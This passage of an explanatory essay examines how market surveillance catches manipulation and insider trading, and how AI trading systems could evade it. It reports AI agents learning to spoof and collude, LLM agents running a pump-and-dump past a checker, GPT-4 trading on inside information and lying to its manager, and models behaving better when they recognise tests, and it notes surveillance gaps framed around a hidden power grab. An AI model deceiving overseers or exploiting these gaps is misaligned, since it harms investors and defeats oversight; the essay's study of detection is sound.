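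Their best detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. After training on ordinary data, it makes larger errors when rebuilding unusual data, so the size of the error measures how unusual the data is. The researchers trained it on 2022, a year with no identified days, and set its threshold using 2023, which had eight. They finalized everything before testing it on 2024.

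The autoencoder flagged all ten of the days SEBI had identified in 2024. It also flagged 31 of the other 199 trading days, so only about a quarter of its 41 alerts matched SEBI's list. Picking 41 days at random would have found about two of the ten, so the detector did much better than chance. One match in every four alerts would also be a good rate for a surveillance team watching a single index. But if the detector raised alerts as often on each of 5,000 shares, the team would have about 205,000 alerts a year to review.

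Some of the 31 extra alerts may have been correct. SEBI examined only Jane Street's 30 most profitable days minute by minute, so it could have missed less profitable days with the same pattern. Chen and Hybinette found that the three measurements contributed to the extra alerts in almost the same proportions as to the alerts on SEBI's days, but they concede that extreme days in general might show those proportions. Two of the strongest extra alerts fell on June 4 and 5, 2024, when India was reacting to a general election result, which could by itself explain extreme price movements.

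The other detectors mostly failed on the days when SEBI alleged marking the close. On July 10, 2024, the index barely moved in the final hour of trading, and public prices showed almost nothing. SEBI could see who was trading, and found that Jane Street accounted for more than 35% of market-wide volume in futures on the index's shares during that hour. Better software could not have found this from public prices, because they don't show who is trading.

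Chen and Hybinette then tested the idea on American shares, using dates from an April 2026 complaint in which the SEC accuses a trader, Harsh Patel, of rapidly buying thinly traded shares and then dumping them more than a thousand times. The speed of the price change was useless as a signal because thinly traded shares often jump. The shape of the movement, a rise over ten minutes followed by a fall within five, worked much better. For one share, a day on the SEC's list scored higher than a randomly chosen other day 91% of the time, and for another share 81% of the time. In a wider test, a detector flagged 30 of 31 alleged days but also 28 of 49 comparison days.

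Both lists of dates rest on allegations. If the Indian tribunal sides with Jane Street, the perfect score will mean that the autoencoder recognises one firm's large, lawful trades. The study is also about known patterns, so it gives no reason to expect such a detector to react to someone who makes money by forecasting prices and buys quietly.

### Algorithms that discover manipulation

People who already manipulate markets will use better tools as they appear. In *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, expects "supercharged manipulation" for this reason. A learning algorithm could also start to manipulate a market even though its owner never asked it to.

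A program trained by reinforcement learning tries different actions, receives a score for the results, and repeats whatever scored well. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, explains how such a program could end up spoofing. A program that is trying to sell happens to enter some buy orders, the price rises, and it sells for more. If profit is its only score, it will do this again without recognizing that the buy orders misled anyone.

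In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd of Bowdoin College gave a trading program in a simulated market the goal of making a profit. It learned on its own to spoof, because that was the best strategy available. He then built a second program to recognise spoofing, and reduced the trading program's reward whenever the second one detected it. The trading program stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before.

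That result matters to anyone trying to build up wealth in secret, because an AI that strayed into spoofing would leave a pattern that surveillance teams know well. Its owner would have a selfish reason to train it not to spoof, even though this would reduce profits somewhat. But the training might not hold. The AFM warns that harmful or covert behaviour can persist despite built-in constraints, and that later training can weaken those constraints.

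*Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites Byrd's later study, *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025), as showing that a trader trained by reinforcement learning can influence other traders through a language model. This makes surveillance harder because the evidence is split between messages and trades, which different organisations usually hold.

Li and colleagues studied how a system that checks one transaction at a time handles a scheme of this kind. They put ten AI agents, all running on a small language model from October 2025, on a simulated crypto exchange. One agent, the "whale", was told to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit. The agents played eight games of 72 rounds each. In four of them, an automated checker examined every financial request and could allow, flag or block it.

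In the game the researchers describe in most detail, the whale and the promoter planned in private messages and praised the token in public, and another agent bought it. The checker blocked several of the whale's attempts to sell. It later let a request through, and the whale's holdings changed in the same round. Each request the checker saw was a plausible trade, and the researchers could see the scheme only by combining the messages, requests and balances. Since the agents were instructed to manipulate, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have thought of it themselves. The checker also had little information and saw none of the other agents' messages.

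### Collusion without a conversation

Spoofing deceives other traders. Learning programs may also come to compete less with one another, which harms the people they trade with at least as much as spoofing does. The economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* to test whether this could happen without any communication between the programs.

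A simplified example shows why informed traders would gain if they all traded less. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110, and that every thousand shares they buy in total raises the price for both by $1. If they compete, each does best by buying about 3,333 shares. The price rises to $106.67 and each earns about $11,100. If each bought only 2,500, the price would stop at $105 and each would earn $12,500. But either could then cheat by buying 3,750, which would earn the cheater about $14,100 and cut the other's profit to about $9,400. Economists often put such outcomes on a scale where the competitive profit is 0 and the profit of a perfect cartel is 1, so a profit of $12,200 each would be about 0.8.

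The informed traders in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's study were reinforcement-learning programs. They had more information about an asset's value than the rest of the market, and their orders moved the price. The rest of the market included long-term investors who hardly react to news. The programs could not send messages and were not instructed to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less, and earned more, than they would have under competition.

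The programs learned to collude in two ways. In some markets, they learned to punish cheating. They couldn't see one another's orders, but a price that had moved too far suggested that one of them had bought too much. All of them then traded aggressively for a while, which cost the cheater more than it had gained. In the example above, cheating earns about an extra $1,600 once, while each round of open competition costs about $1,400, so two rounds of punishment are enough. This works only if the price reveals cheating. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that it broke down when prices were very efficient, when the gap in information was extreme, or when there were too many informed traders.

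The researchers call the other route "artificial stupidity". A program that loses money on a large order through bad luck may rate large orders poorly and seldom try them again. A single cautious program would lose business to rivals that place larger orders. But when all the programs learn in the same way, they all become cautious, and their profits rise even though none has learned to threaten the others with punishment. This happened even in the markets where punishment broke down.

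In both cases prices carried less information because the traders who knew the asset's true value were limiting their trades. A surveillance team would struggle to detect this, since nobody places a false order or sends an incriminating message, and the harm comes from trades that don't happen. Investigators would have to show that the price took too long to reflect the news and that it would have adjusted faster if the traders had competed harder.

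### Whether real markets are too complicated for this

A trading firm could object that these simulated markets are too simple to represent real ones. The programs faced the same few rivals and the same rules for a huge number of rounds, while real traders come and go and conditions change before a program could learn such subtle habits. Real markets also attract newcomers, who would take any easy profits that informed traders passed up. The Li experiment is artificial in another way, because the agents' trades could not move the price of established cryptocurrencies and they could pump only the tokens they invented.

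Firms' actual use of AI also lags behind the simulations. The AFM wrote in April 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread and that people normally still approved and governed what the models did. The Bank of England told a parliamentary committee in 2026 that financial firms had generally not yet adopted more advanced forms of AI.

Traders have sometimes avoided competing with one another even in complicated markets. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, even though some of those shares had dozens of competing dealers. Many of the gaps narrowed soon after newspapers reported the finding, and the dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit.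 Investigators found recordings of dealers pressing one another to keep to the convention, so this was not collusion without communication. But the case weakens the argument that competition among many professionals will always break such habits.

The simulations can't show how common learned collusion is in real markets or how much it costs investors, but they do show that it requires neither an agreement nor bad intentions. Trading in some real markets is also concentrated in a handful of firms rather than spread across a vast crowd, which makes those markets more like the simulations. The AFM worries about this concentration because a few large companies tend to own the computing power and data that AI trading requires, and because firms that constantly meet in the market can learn to recognise one another and adapt.

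### Laws written for people with intentions

American law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel the order. Prosecutors proved Coscia's intent partly through the programmer he had hired, who testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would work like a decoy. If the program had learned to spoof on its own, there would have been no such request for a witness to describe. Its owner could truthfully say that he had only asked for profit. An owner who suspected what the program was doing and chose not to look could say the same, and a prosecutor would have trouble telling the two apart.

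Cartel law has a similar gap. The American ban on price-fixing requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and the European one requires an agreement or a concerted practice. There is no agreement when programs separately learn to compete less aggressively. Competition authorities face the same difficulty with shops that let software set their prices. Investigators would have some human conduct to examine if the programs' owners had chosen them together, or had bought them from a supplier who promised that rivals would cooperate.

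European law on manipulation fits the problem better. The Market Abuse Regulation covers trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about a price. A regulator can impose a fine without proving intent, though criminal punishment generally requires it. The AFM says a firm remains fully accountable for what its self-learning models do, however complex they are. A Dutch firm whose program had learned to spoof could therefore not easily avoid a fine by arguing that nobody intended it.

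If regulators punish effects alone, a trader who cancels orders for honest reasons has more to fear, and those who quote prices may do so less generously. This approach also resolves only the question of blame, so someone still has to notice the spoofing first. For silent collusion, the regulator would also have to explain which signal was false.

### Warnings from the Dutch regulator and the Bank of England

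The AFM's report is exploratory and contains no enforcement case against a learning algorithm. Its proposals mainly concern records. Firms should be able to show which version of a model was trading, when they retrained it, how they changed its objective and when a person stepped in. A named person or company should be responsible for every AI agent that can place orders, and for any agents that agent creates. Without such records, an investigator may find that the model behind a suspicious trade has since changed and behaves differently.

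The AFM also expects manipulators to target the information that trading programs read. In April 2025, an account on X with about 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500, the main American share index, swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, before the White House denied the story. Whether or not anyone profited, that day's order records would show mostly honest traders reacting to what they had read. The AFM therefore thinks surveillance has to extend to poisoned data and planted stories, and that the Market Abuse Regulation may need to be reinterpreted to cover them.

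The regulator has begun to put some of this into practice. In April 2026 it told firms that this year's mandatory self-assessments of their trading algorithms would focus on machine learning, among other things, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight*.

In a speech on November 11, 2026, called *Principals and Agents*, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (reported in Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Hall had already discussed the danger AI models might pose to financial stability in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* In April 2025, his committee suggested that a model might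 learn that market stress is profitable and then act to make it more likely.

An AI like that would be both useful and risky to an actor with secret plans. A crash can make a well-prepared trader rich within hours, but it also leads regulators to examine the trading records. They might not find the paper trail the AFM proposed, because European rules on testing and documenting algorithms apply mainly to investment firms, and a company that trades only its own money through a broker may not count as one. Such a company would still be subject to the ban on manipulation, but it would hold most of the evidence about what its model had learned.

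## How trading on secret information is detected

Unlike a manipulator, who has to do something odd to the price, someone trading on secret information can buy shares with an ordinary order they intend to keep. The offence lies in what they knew when they placed the order, which order records don't show. Investigators therefore start with timing, looking for people who bought shortly before good news or sold shortly before bad news. They then try to connect those people to someone who knew the news in advance.

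### Starting from the news or from the trader

An event-based screen starts after an announcement moves a share price and searches earlier trades for accounts that profited. FINRA runs the main American one on behalf of the exchanges, and two of its managers describe the work in the podcast interview *Insider Trading Detection* (2024). Investigators narrow the millions of trades around an announcement to the most suspicious accounts, find out who knew the news early, and look for links between the two groups, for example by using social media and checking whether people live near one another. An investigation takes about six to eight months. A staff of about 65 made more than 450 referrals to the SEC and other authorities in 2023.

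This method depends on an event, so if a trader profits from prices that drift for months without any announcement, FINRA has no date to look back from.

A trader-based screen starts with an account and checks whether its trades have been too well timed across many different shares. The SEC created a Market Abuse Unit in 2010 partly to develop this approach, and the unit's main tool is a system called ARTEMIS. Daniel Hawke, a former chief of the unit, explains in *SEC Data Analysis in Insider Trading Investigations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) that ARTEMIS combines about 10 billion share and option trades with information on account holders and ranks the trades by several measures. The SEC doesn't publish those measures.

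Repeated well-timed purchases are strong evidence that a trader isn't just lucky. Suppose 5% of listed companies receive a takeover bid each year. A random purchase then has about a 0.2% chance of falling in the two weeks before a bid, and someone who makes 40 such purchases has roughly a 1.4 in a million chance that four or more will fall in that window. Among ten million people trading like this, about 14 would still do so by luck. Anyone good at predicting takeovers from public information would do so far more often, so the screen can help rule out luck but can't distinguish skilled traders from those trading illegally on secret information.

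The SEC looks for a common source of information behind suspicious trades. Hawke describes the case of Fei Yan, whom the SEC charged after it noticed profitable trades ahead of deals that the same law firm had advised on. Yan's wife worked at the firm. He had searched the internet for how the SEC detects unusual trades, and had used an account in another name.

Trader-based screening was slow to produce cases. Fortune (2016) reported that it had started nine insider-trading cases since 2014, about 7% of the total, while most of the others began with a FINRA referral or a tip. The SEC has had ten years to improve its tools since then. In May 2026, American prosecutors charged 30 people over an alleged scheme to steal merger plans from law firms, according to the Justice Department's *Thirty Individuals Charged in Global Insider Trading Scheme*. *From Patterns to Proof* (2026), a commentary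 by the law firm Freshfields, presents the SEC's parallel case as a triumph of pattern analysis. If the allegations are true, though, the group traded ahead of nearly 30 deals over about a decade, the pattern ARTEMIS was meant to find, and the authorities took most of that time to stop it.

### From a takeover to a guilty plea

In February 2023 the oil company BP announced that it would buy TravelCenters of America, a chain of truck stops, and TravelCenters' shares rose by more than 70%. Karen Braine, the head of FINRA's programme, recounts in *FINRA Plays a Vital Role in Exposing Insider Trading* that the jump led FINRA to open an investigation and request information from both companies. A BP manager who had worked on the deal complained to a colleague about how much information FINRA wanted, and mentioned the conversation to her husband, Tyler Loudon.

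A week later Loudon confessed to her that he had bought TravelCenters shares because of what he had heard from her about the deal. He had bought about 46,000 shares and made $1.76 million. She told her supervisor, and BP's lawyers told FINRA. Within days FINRA referred the case to the SEC and the FBI. The charges came about a year after the announcement, and Loudon pleaded guilty.

FINRA might well have found Loudon anyway, since he had bought shares and was married to someone who knew about the deal. But his confession supplied the hardest part of the proof. In another case from the podcast, FINRA asked the bank J.P. Morgan about trading by the father of an employee, Sean Stewart. Stewart insisted that his father had chosen the shares independently, then moved to another firm and tipped his father about three more deals. The case against Stewart came to depend on a family friend who had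 placed the later trades and agreed to wear a recording device.

Without such witnesses, well-timed trades may not be enough to win in court. According to Fortune (2022), the SEC had sometimes sued with little more than an expert's opinion that the trades were statistically improbable and evidence that the trader had been in touch with an insider. In December 2021 a federal judge in Virginia threw out one such case mid-trial, though an appeals court later revived it.

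These investigations depend on people who talk, feel guilty or lie badly. Fewer such people would be involved if an AI system both learned a secret and traded on it. Whoever ran the system might still know what it had done, and FINRA would still send its letter.

### Kyle's model of an informed trader

Some screens look for unusual trading volume before news, on the theory that an insider's purchases add to the normal volume. A 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle, in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, explains why the extra volume might be hard to see.

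The model has three kinds of participant. One informed trader knows that a share is worth *v*, while the market price is *p₀*. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as needing cash. Market makers set the price after seeing only the net total of all orders, so they can't tell which part came from the informed trader.

Two quantities determine the result. The first, σᵥ, is the standard deviation of the share's true value around the market price, and measures how much there is to know. The second, σᵤ, is the standard deviation of the noise traders' net orders. Market makers raise the price by an amount λ for every share of net buying, so λ measures price impact. If the informed trader buys *x* shares, the expected profit is *x*(*v* − *p₀* − λ*x*), which is largest when *x* = (*v* − *p₀*)/2λ. Market makers know that the trader will reason like this, and choose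 the λ at which they break even on average. That gives

λ = σᵥ / 2σᵤ

*x* = (σᵤ / σᵥ) × (*v* − *p₀*)

Price impact, λ, is half the ratio of the typical gap between a share's true value and its price to the typical size of noise traders' net orders. Suppose a share trades at $50, its true value typically differs from that by $4, and noise traders' net orders are typically 100,000 shares. Then λ is $2 per 100,000 shares. If a secret takeover bid makes the share worth $54, a trader who knows about it buys 100,000 shares, the expected price rises to $52, and the expected profit is $200,000. With four times as much noise, the trader would buy 400,000 shares at the same expected price, for an expected profit of $800,000.

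In this one-round version, the informed order is as large as a typical noise order, so a volume screen might catch it. Kyle then let trading continue until the news came out. In that version, the informed trader does best by buying gradually, and the price drifts steadily towards $54. In the limit of continuous trading, the informed purchases at any moment are tiny compared with the noise, and the total order flow looks statistically the same to a market maker as noise alone. The informed trader's expected profit doubles to $400,000.

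The informed trader in Kyle's model spreads out orders to get a better price and doesn't worry about being caught. A volume screen would still struggle to detect this trading because, like the market makers, it sees only total orders. Regulators can also see account records in the CAT, so an event-based screen can find an account that bought 100,000 shares in the weeks before a takeover bid, even if total volume looked normal. Kyle's model is therefore a strong argument against relying on volume, but a much weaker one against examining individual accounts.

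### How real insiders traded

*Chasing Private Information* (2019), by the economists Marcin Kacperczyk and Emiliano Pagnotta, tested ideas like these on more than 5,000 trades that people pursued by the SEC had made using non-public information. Volume and volatility were abnormally high on the days of those trades, contrary to the simplest reading of Kyle. But the gap between buying and selling prices, which should widen when market makers fear informed traders, was narrower than usual, so a screen that treated wide gaps as a warning would have pointed to the wrong days.

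Insiders may have added to the high volume, or they may have traded when the market was already busy. The SEC may also have found these people because their trading stood out, in which case the sample contains too few insiders who traded inconspicuously.

Their later paper, *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (2024), used 530 SEC investigations to study how insiders respond to changes in expected penalties. When insiders faced greater legal risk, they traded earlier, less aggressively, and only on more valuable tips. Deterrence therefore works, at least partly, but tougher enforcement also changes the trades that surveillance teams are trying to find, so a detector trained on old cases may gradually go out of date.

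Trading on secret information leaves a clearer trace in options. A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price until a set date. If a share costs $50, the right to buy it at $55 over the next month might cost 25 cents. After a takeover bid at $65, that option would be worth about $10, or 40 times as much. Few people normally buy options that pay off only if a single company's share price rises sharply, so even modest demand can look abnormal.

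Patrick Augustin, Menachem Brenner and Marti Subrahmanyam looked for this demand before 1,859 American takeovers announced between 1996 and 2012. In *Informed Options Trading Prior to Takeover Announcements* (2019), they found abnormal option volume ahead of about a quarter of the deals, especially in options that were cheap and about to expire. More than half of this volume had no plausible innocent explanation, such as rumours or a predictable deal. The trades resembled those in SEC lawsuits, although the SEC had sued over only about 5% of the deals.

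These studies are about people who learned one valuable secret and traded on it. A superhuman forecaster that made a small profit on each of a hundred thousand trades would have no reason to concentrate its trading in options close to expiry before a takeover.

### What an AI company knows

Whether a trade by an AI company or its staff counts as insider trading depends on whose secret it is and who is trading. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that insider trading under American securities law involves breaching a duty, which may be owed to the company concerned, its shareholders or the source of the information.

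The clearest case is an AI company searching its customers' data, such as bankers' confidential drafts, for trading ideas. This would deceive the customers, who normally supply the data under a promise of confidentiality.

The law is nearly as clear about trading on knowledge of a coming deal. In October 2025, the chipmaker AMD's shares rose by about 24% in a day when it announced that it would supply OpenAI. People at both companies had known beforehand, and any of them who had used that knowledge to buy AMD shares would very probably have broken the law.

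Trading on knowledge of an unreleased AI model is harder to detect. An employee who sees such a model do the work of a well-known software product, and bets against that product's maker, is misusing the employer's secret, even though the shares belong to a different company. In 2024, a jury found Matthew Panuwat liable for this kind of trading, which lawyers call shadow trading. He was an executive at a drug company that was about to be taken over, and he made more than $100,000 by buying options in a similar company.

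If the AI company itself makes the bet, it isn't deceiving the source of the secret, because the secret is its own. American law generally lets a bidder buy some of a target's shares before announcing its bid, and an AI company could argue that it may likewise bet against firms its next model will hurt. This argument doesn't extend to trading its own shares, because it owes duties to its shareholders. The European ban is wider. It applies to anyone who knowingly uses inside information, even without a breach of duty, and the information can concern the affected company indirectly. It seems unsettled whether the ban covers information about a competitor's unreleased model.

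Trading on secret knowledge of an AI model could yield enormous profits. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value on January 27, 2025, as investors reacted to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's founder also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer. No public evidence suggests that High-Flyer bet on the fall, but anyone who had seen the model's results early could have done so.

American rules are looser still in commodity markets. Levin and colleagues explain that under the CFTC's Rule 180.1, trading on valuable private information is generally fraudulent only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. This makes practical sense, since farmers and airlines could hardly use futures if they had to ignore what they knew about their own harvests or fuel needs.

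Even lawful forecasting from public information can attract questions from regulators. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the SEC had sent subpoenas to Wall Street banks in an inquiry related to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund known for its bets on AI. An inquiry is not an accusation and can end without any action. The fund said regulators could be expected to examine high-profile funds with large gains or dramatic losses.

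An AI company's size could also weaken the method that caught Yan. Investigators found him because his profitable trades led back to one law firm. If most large banks and law firms used the same company's AI, that company would have a client on almost every deal, so any successful trade it made would appear to be based on a client's secret information, even if it wasn't. To find out whether it was, investigators would need reliable records of what data the trading model had received.

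Companies themselves can limit their employees' ability to time share sales around a secret. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that Anthropic, before going public, considered requiring ordinary employees as well as executives to sell their shares through plans set in advance. But this requirement would cover only Anthropic's own shares, and much of what its staff know could also move the shares of suppliers, customers and competitors.

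### Bets on model releases, raids and search results

Prediction markets let people bet directly on such secrets. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of five cents implies a chance of about 5%. The two best-known platforms are Kalshi, which checks its customers' identities, and Polymarket, whose international site records anonymous bets on a public blockchain.

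AI companies have already had trouble with prediction markets. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that in December 2025 a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total. News emerged in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI has not revealed what the employee bet on, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes WIRED's original report.

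The data company Unusual Whales examined OpenAI-related bets and flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that, in the most striking case, 13 accounts opened within 40 hours of the launch of OpenAI's browser together bet $309,486 on the launch date. This pattern is suspicious but doesn't identify anyone, because staff, business partners, and friends of either could all have known the date, and other bettors could have copied them.

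In the largest of these cases to reach a court, prosecutors in May 2026 accused a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, of using internal data on search trends to bet on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he risked about $2.75 million between mid-October and early December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Other bettors noticed the account before the authorities acted. Allyn (2026) reports in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* that people on the chat service Discord pointed to its large bets before Google published its results, and suggested copying them.

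Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, faces charges over bets on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid he allegedly helped plan. He is accused of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026). Prosecutors say he opened his account around December 26, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Soldier Charged With Using Classified Data to Bet on Maduro*, 2026), and they announced the charges less than four months later. They were the CFTC's first insider-trading charges over event contracts (Axios, *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid*, 2026).

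Kalshi has acted on much smaller sums. It fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years over about $4,000 of trades on his employer's videos, on which he had "near-perfect" success, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In October 2026, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets on the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026). It also plans to ask some traders where they work, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*.

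So platforms, strangers and prosecutors noticed some very small traders, and in both criminal cases prosecutors brought charges within eight months of the first suspicious bets. Kyle's model helps to explain why. Few people have an innocent reason to bet heavily that an obscure singer will top Google's search list, so there are few other large bets to hide an informed one. With so little other trading, these markets are also too small to finance a power grab.

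Public records also attract imitators. ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* studied Polymarket bets on military events. A class of highly successful accounts earned an average return of 132%, while the big bettors and automated traders who tended to follow them lost 1% or 2%. Some of the successful accounts may have been lucky. But anyone who is repeatedly right in such a market can expect others to copy their bets, which makes it harder to keep buying at low prices.

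Outsiders can't follow individual accounts in the share market. In April 2026, a letter from senators raised concerns about large positions in shares and related derivatives taken shortly before government decisions on tariffs and the war in Iran (Sen. Warner's office, 2026). The press could report the trades, but only a regulator could find out who made them, and an official planning to profit from government secrets might have some influence over the regulator.

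### Models that trade on a tip

In each of these cases a person allegedly decided to misuse a secret. In 2023 Apollo Research showed that an AI model could do the same without being told to. Its researchers had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio under pressure to improve its results. A simulated colleague then mentioned a forthcoming merger and warned that management would disapprove of trading on it. The model bought the shares in about three-quarters of the runs, and in about 90% of those it gave its manager a false reason for the trade.

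GPT-4 is long obsolete, and the researchers designed the situation to tempt it. The experiment still matters because it was the first clear demonstration that a model could commit insider trading and hide it. Telling the model not to trade on inside information greatly reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

In February 2025, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a paper by another Apollo team, used the same scenario to test whether the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B could reveal the lie. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns the numbers inside a neural network into a score, in this case for deception. The team trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers, then applied them to more realistic situations, including the concealed insider trade. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95%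 to 99% of deceptive answers, but the team still judged them too weak to be a robust defence.

Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo tried to prevent covert behaviour by training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from written rules against it. They tested the models in many situations where hiding something would help with the task. The share of tests in which o3 acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of the improvement came from the trained models recognising more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they believed the situation was real.

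A bank that wanted an honest trading agent could use both methods. It could also compare the agent's explanation of each trade with a log of the information the agent had received, which would have exposed GPT-4's false excuse at once. A regulator normally has neither the log nor access to the model's internal activity, and would see only a well-timed purchase from an account in the company's name. An owner who wanted the model to trade on tips could choose not to install a probe.

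## What share of market abuse is caught

All the cases described so far came to light, so they are a poor guide to how often people get away with market abuse. Calculating a detection rate requires the total number of violations, including those that nobody reported. Economists have estimated the rate for two offences. In the periods they studied, American authorities caught very roughly one in seven instances of insider trading before company news, and American and Canadian regulators prosecuted about one in 300 instances of one kind of price manipulation. Both numbers need careful interpretation, partly because they are rates per instance, and a trader who breaks the law twenty times has twenty chances of being caught.

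### Inferring what prosecutions miss

These estimates come from detection-controlled estimation, a method the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed in 1990. It jointly models how likely a violation is and how likely the authorities are to catch it if it happens.

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, explain the idea with an imaginary population of 100 people, half with a high IQ and half with a low one. Each half contains ten manipulators. The authorities catch nine of the low-IQ manipulators but only one of the high-IQ ones. Anyone who counted the prosecutions would conclude that 10% of people are manipulators, when the true share is 20%, and that people with low IQs are nine times as likely to be one, when both groups are equally likely.

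Now suppose the manipulators are also the only people in the population who are comfortable with risk, and a researcher can observe this trait. In the low-IQ half, prosecutors have charged nine of the ten risk-takers. The researcher applies that 90% to the ten risk-takers in the high-IQ half and infers nine manipulators there instead of one. The new total is 18, much closer to the true 20. The full method improves both estimates at once rather than in a single pass, and if its assumptions hold, it does not systematically undercount.

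Let V be the probability of a violation and D the probability that the authorities detect and prosecute it if it occurs. The probability of seeing a prosecution is then V × D, and researchers can estimate only this product from prosecutions alone. If 5% of mergers lead to a prosecution, insiders may be trading before half of them and getting caught a tenth of the time, or trading before a tenth and getting caught half the time. To separate V from D, researchers need something that affects one but not the other. Events after the violation can affect D alone. For example, if a share price falls back the morning after someone has pushed it up, investigators may notice, but the manipulator couldn't have seen that fall when deciding whether to go ahead.

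### Manipulated closing prices

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš applied the method to marking the close. They searched American and Canadian legal records and found 184 usable instances between 1998 and 2005, each involving one share on one day. They compared these with about 1.25 million other closing prices from the same four exchanges.

Researchers estimated that about 1.1% of closing prices were manipulated, and that for every instance that led to a prosecution, another 308 to 326 did not. In a market with 5,000 listed stocks and 250 trading days a year, a rate of 1% would mean 12,500 manipulated closing prices annually.

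Regulators probably knew about some of the unprosecuted manipulation. The model treats detection and prosecution as a single step, but regulators told the researchers that they drop a significant proportion of the cases they find. They often can't prove intent without a recorded phone call or an email, so they may just warn the trader. This matters for a hidden power grab because a regulator who has warned a trader already knows who the trader is. The chance of being noticed must be higher than one in 300, but the study gives no way to calculate how much higher.

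Manipulators also seem to act when they are less likely to be caught. On the 1% of share-days with the highest modelled probability of manipulation, the estimated chance that surveillance alerts would lead to a manipulated price being detected was 0.06%, compared with 4.5% on other days. More money for regulators appeared to help. A 1% increase in a regulator's budget per listed share was associated with 2% less manipulation and a 1.5% higher prosecution rate.

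### Insider trading before mergers and earnings

*How much insider trading happens in stock markets?* (Patel and Putniņš, 2021) applied a similar model to American company announcements from 1996 to 2016. Prosecutors had brought insider-trading cases over 365 of 6,712 mergers and 88 of 162,677 quarterly earnings announcements. The researchers estimated that insider trading had taken place before about one in five mergers (95% confidence interval 16% to 23%) and one in 20 earnings announcements (3% to 9%). They put the chance of detection and prosecution at about 15% for both.

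Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam found abnormal option trading before about a quarter of takeovers, which roughly agrees with the merger estimate. Some of that trading may have been innocent, however, and option data would not show insiders who bought only shares.

The 15% detection rate is harder to accept because it doesn't match the paper's own counts. If insiders traded before 19.8% of the 6,712 mergers, they traded before about 1,326, and the 365 mergers with prosecutions are 28% of those. For earnings, the same calculation gives about 8,250 announcements with insider trading, and prosecutors acted on 1% of them.

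Part of the difference may come from averaging. The 15% is the average estimated chance of detection across all announcements, including those where insider trading was unlikely, so it may not equal the share of actual violations caught. But the gap for earnings is very large. The model's estimates imply prosecutions over about 0.7% of earnings announcements, 13 times the actual figure of 0.05%. Patel and Putniņš describe these figures as close because both are below 1%. It seems safer to put the detection rate between one in seven and one in four for mergers, and between one in a hundred and one in seven for earnings.

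### Rising detection and rewards for informers

The estimated detection rate rose over the two decades, though not steadily. For mergers it climbed from about 5% in 1996 to 30% in 2007, then fell to around 10% during the financial crisis. For earnings it was below 3% until 2002, about 15% from 2003 to 2009, and about 35% after that. The SEC's budget per listed share grew fivefold between 1996 and 2007, which probably explains some of the early increase.

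Patel and Putniņš attribute much of the later rise to the SEC's whistleblower programme. Since 2010 the agency has been able to pay informers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties of more than $1 million. They estimate that the programme roughly tripled the chance of detecting insider trading before earnings announcements. They also estimate that insider trading became less frequent afterwards, falling from over 10% to below 5% before earnings announcements and from 27% in 2010 to 21% in 2016 before mergers.

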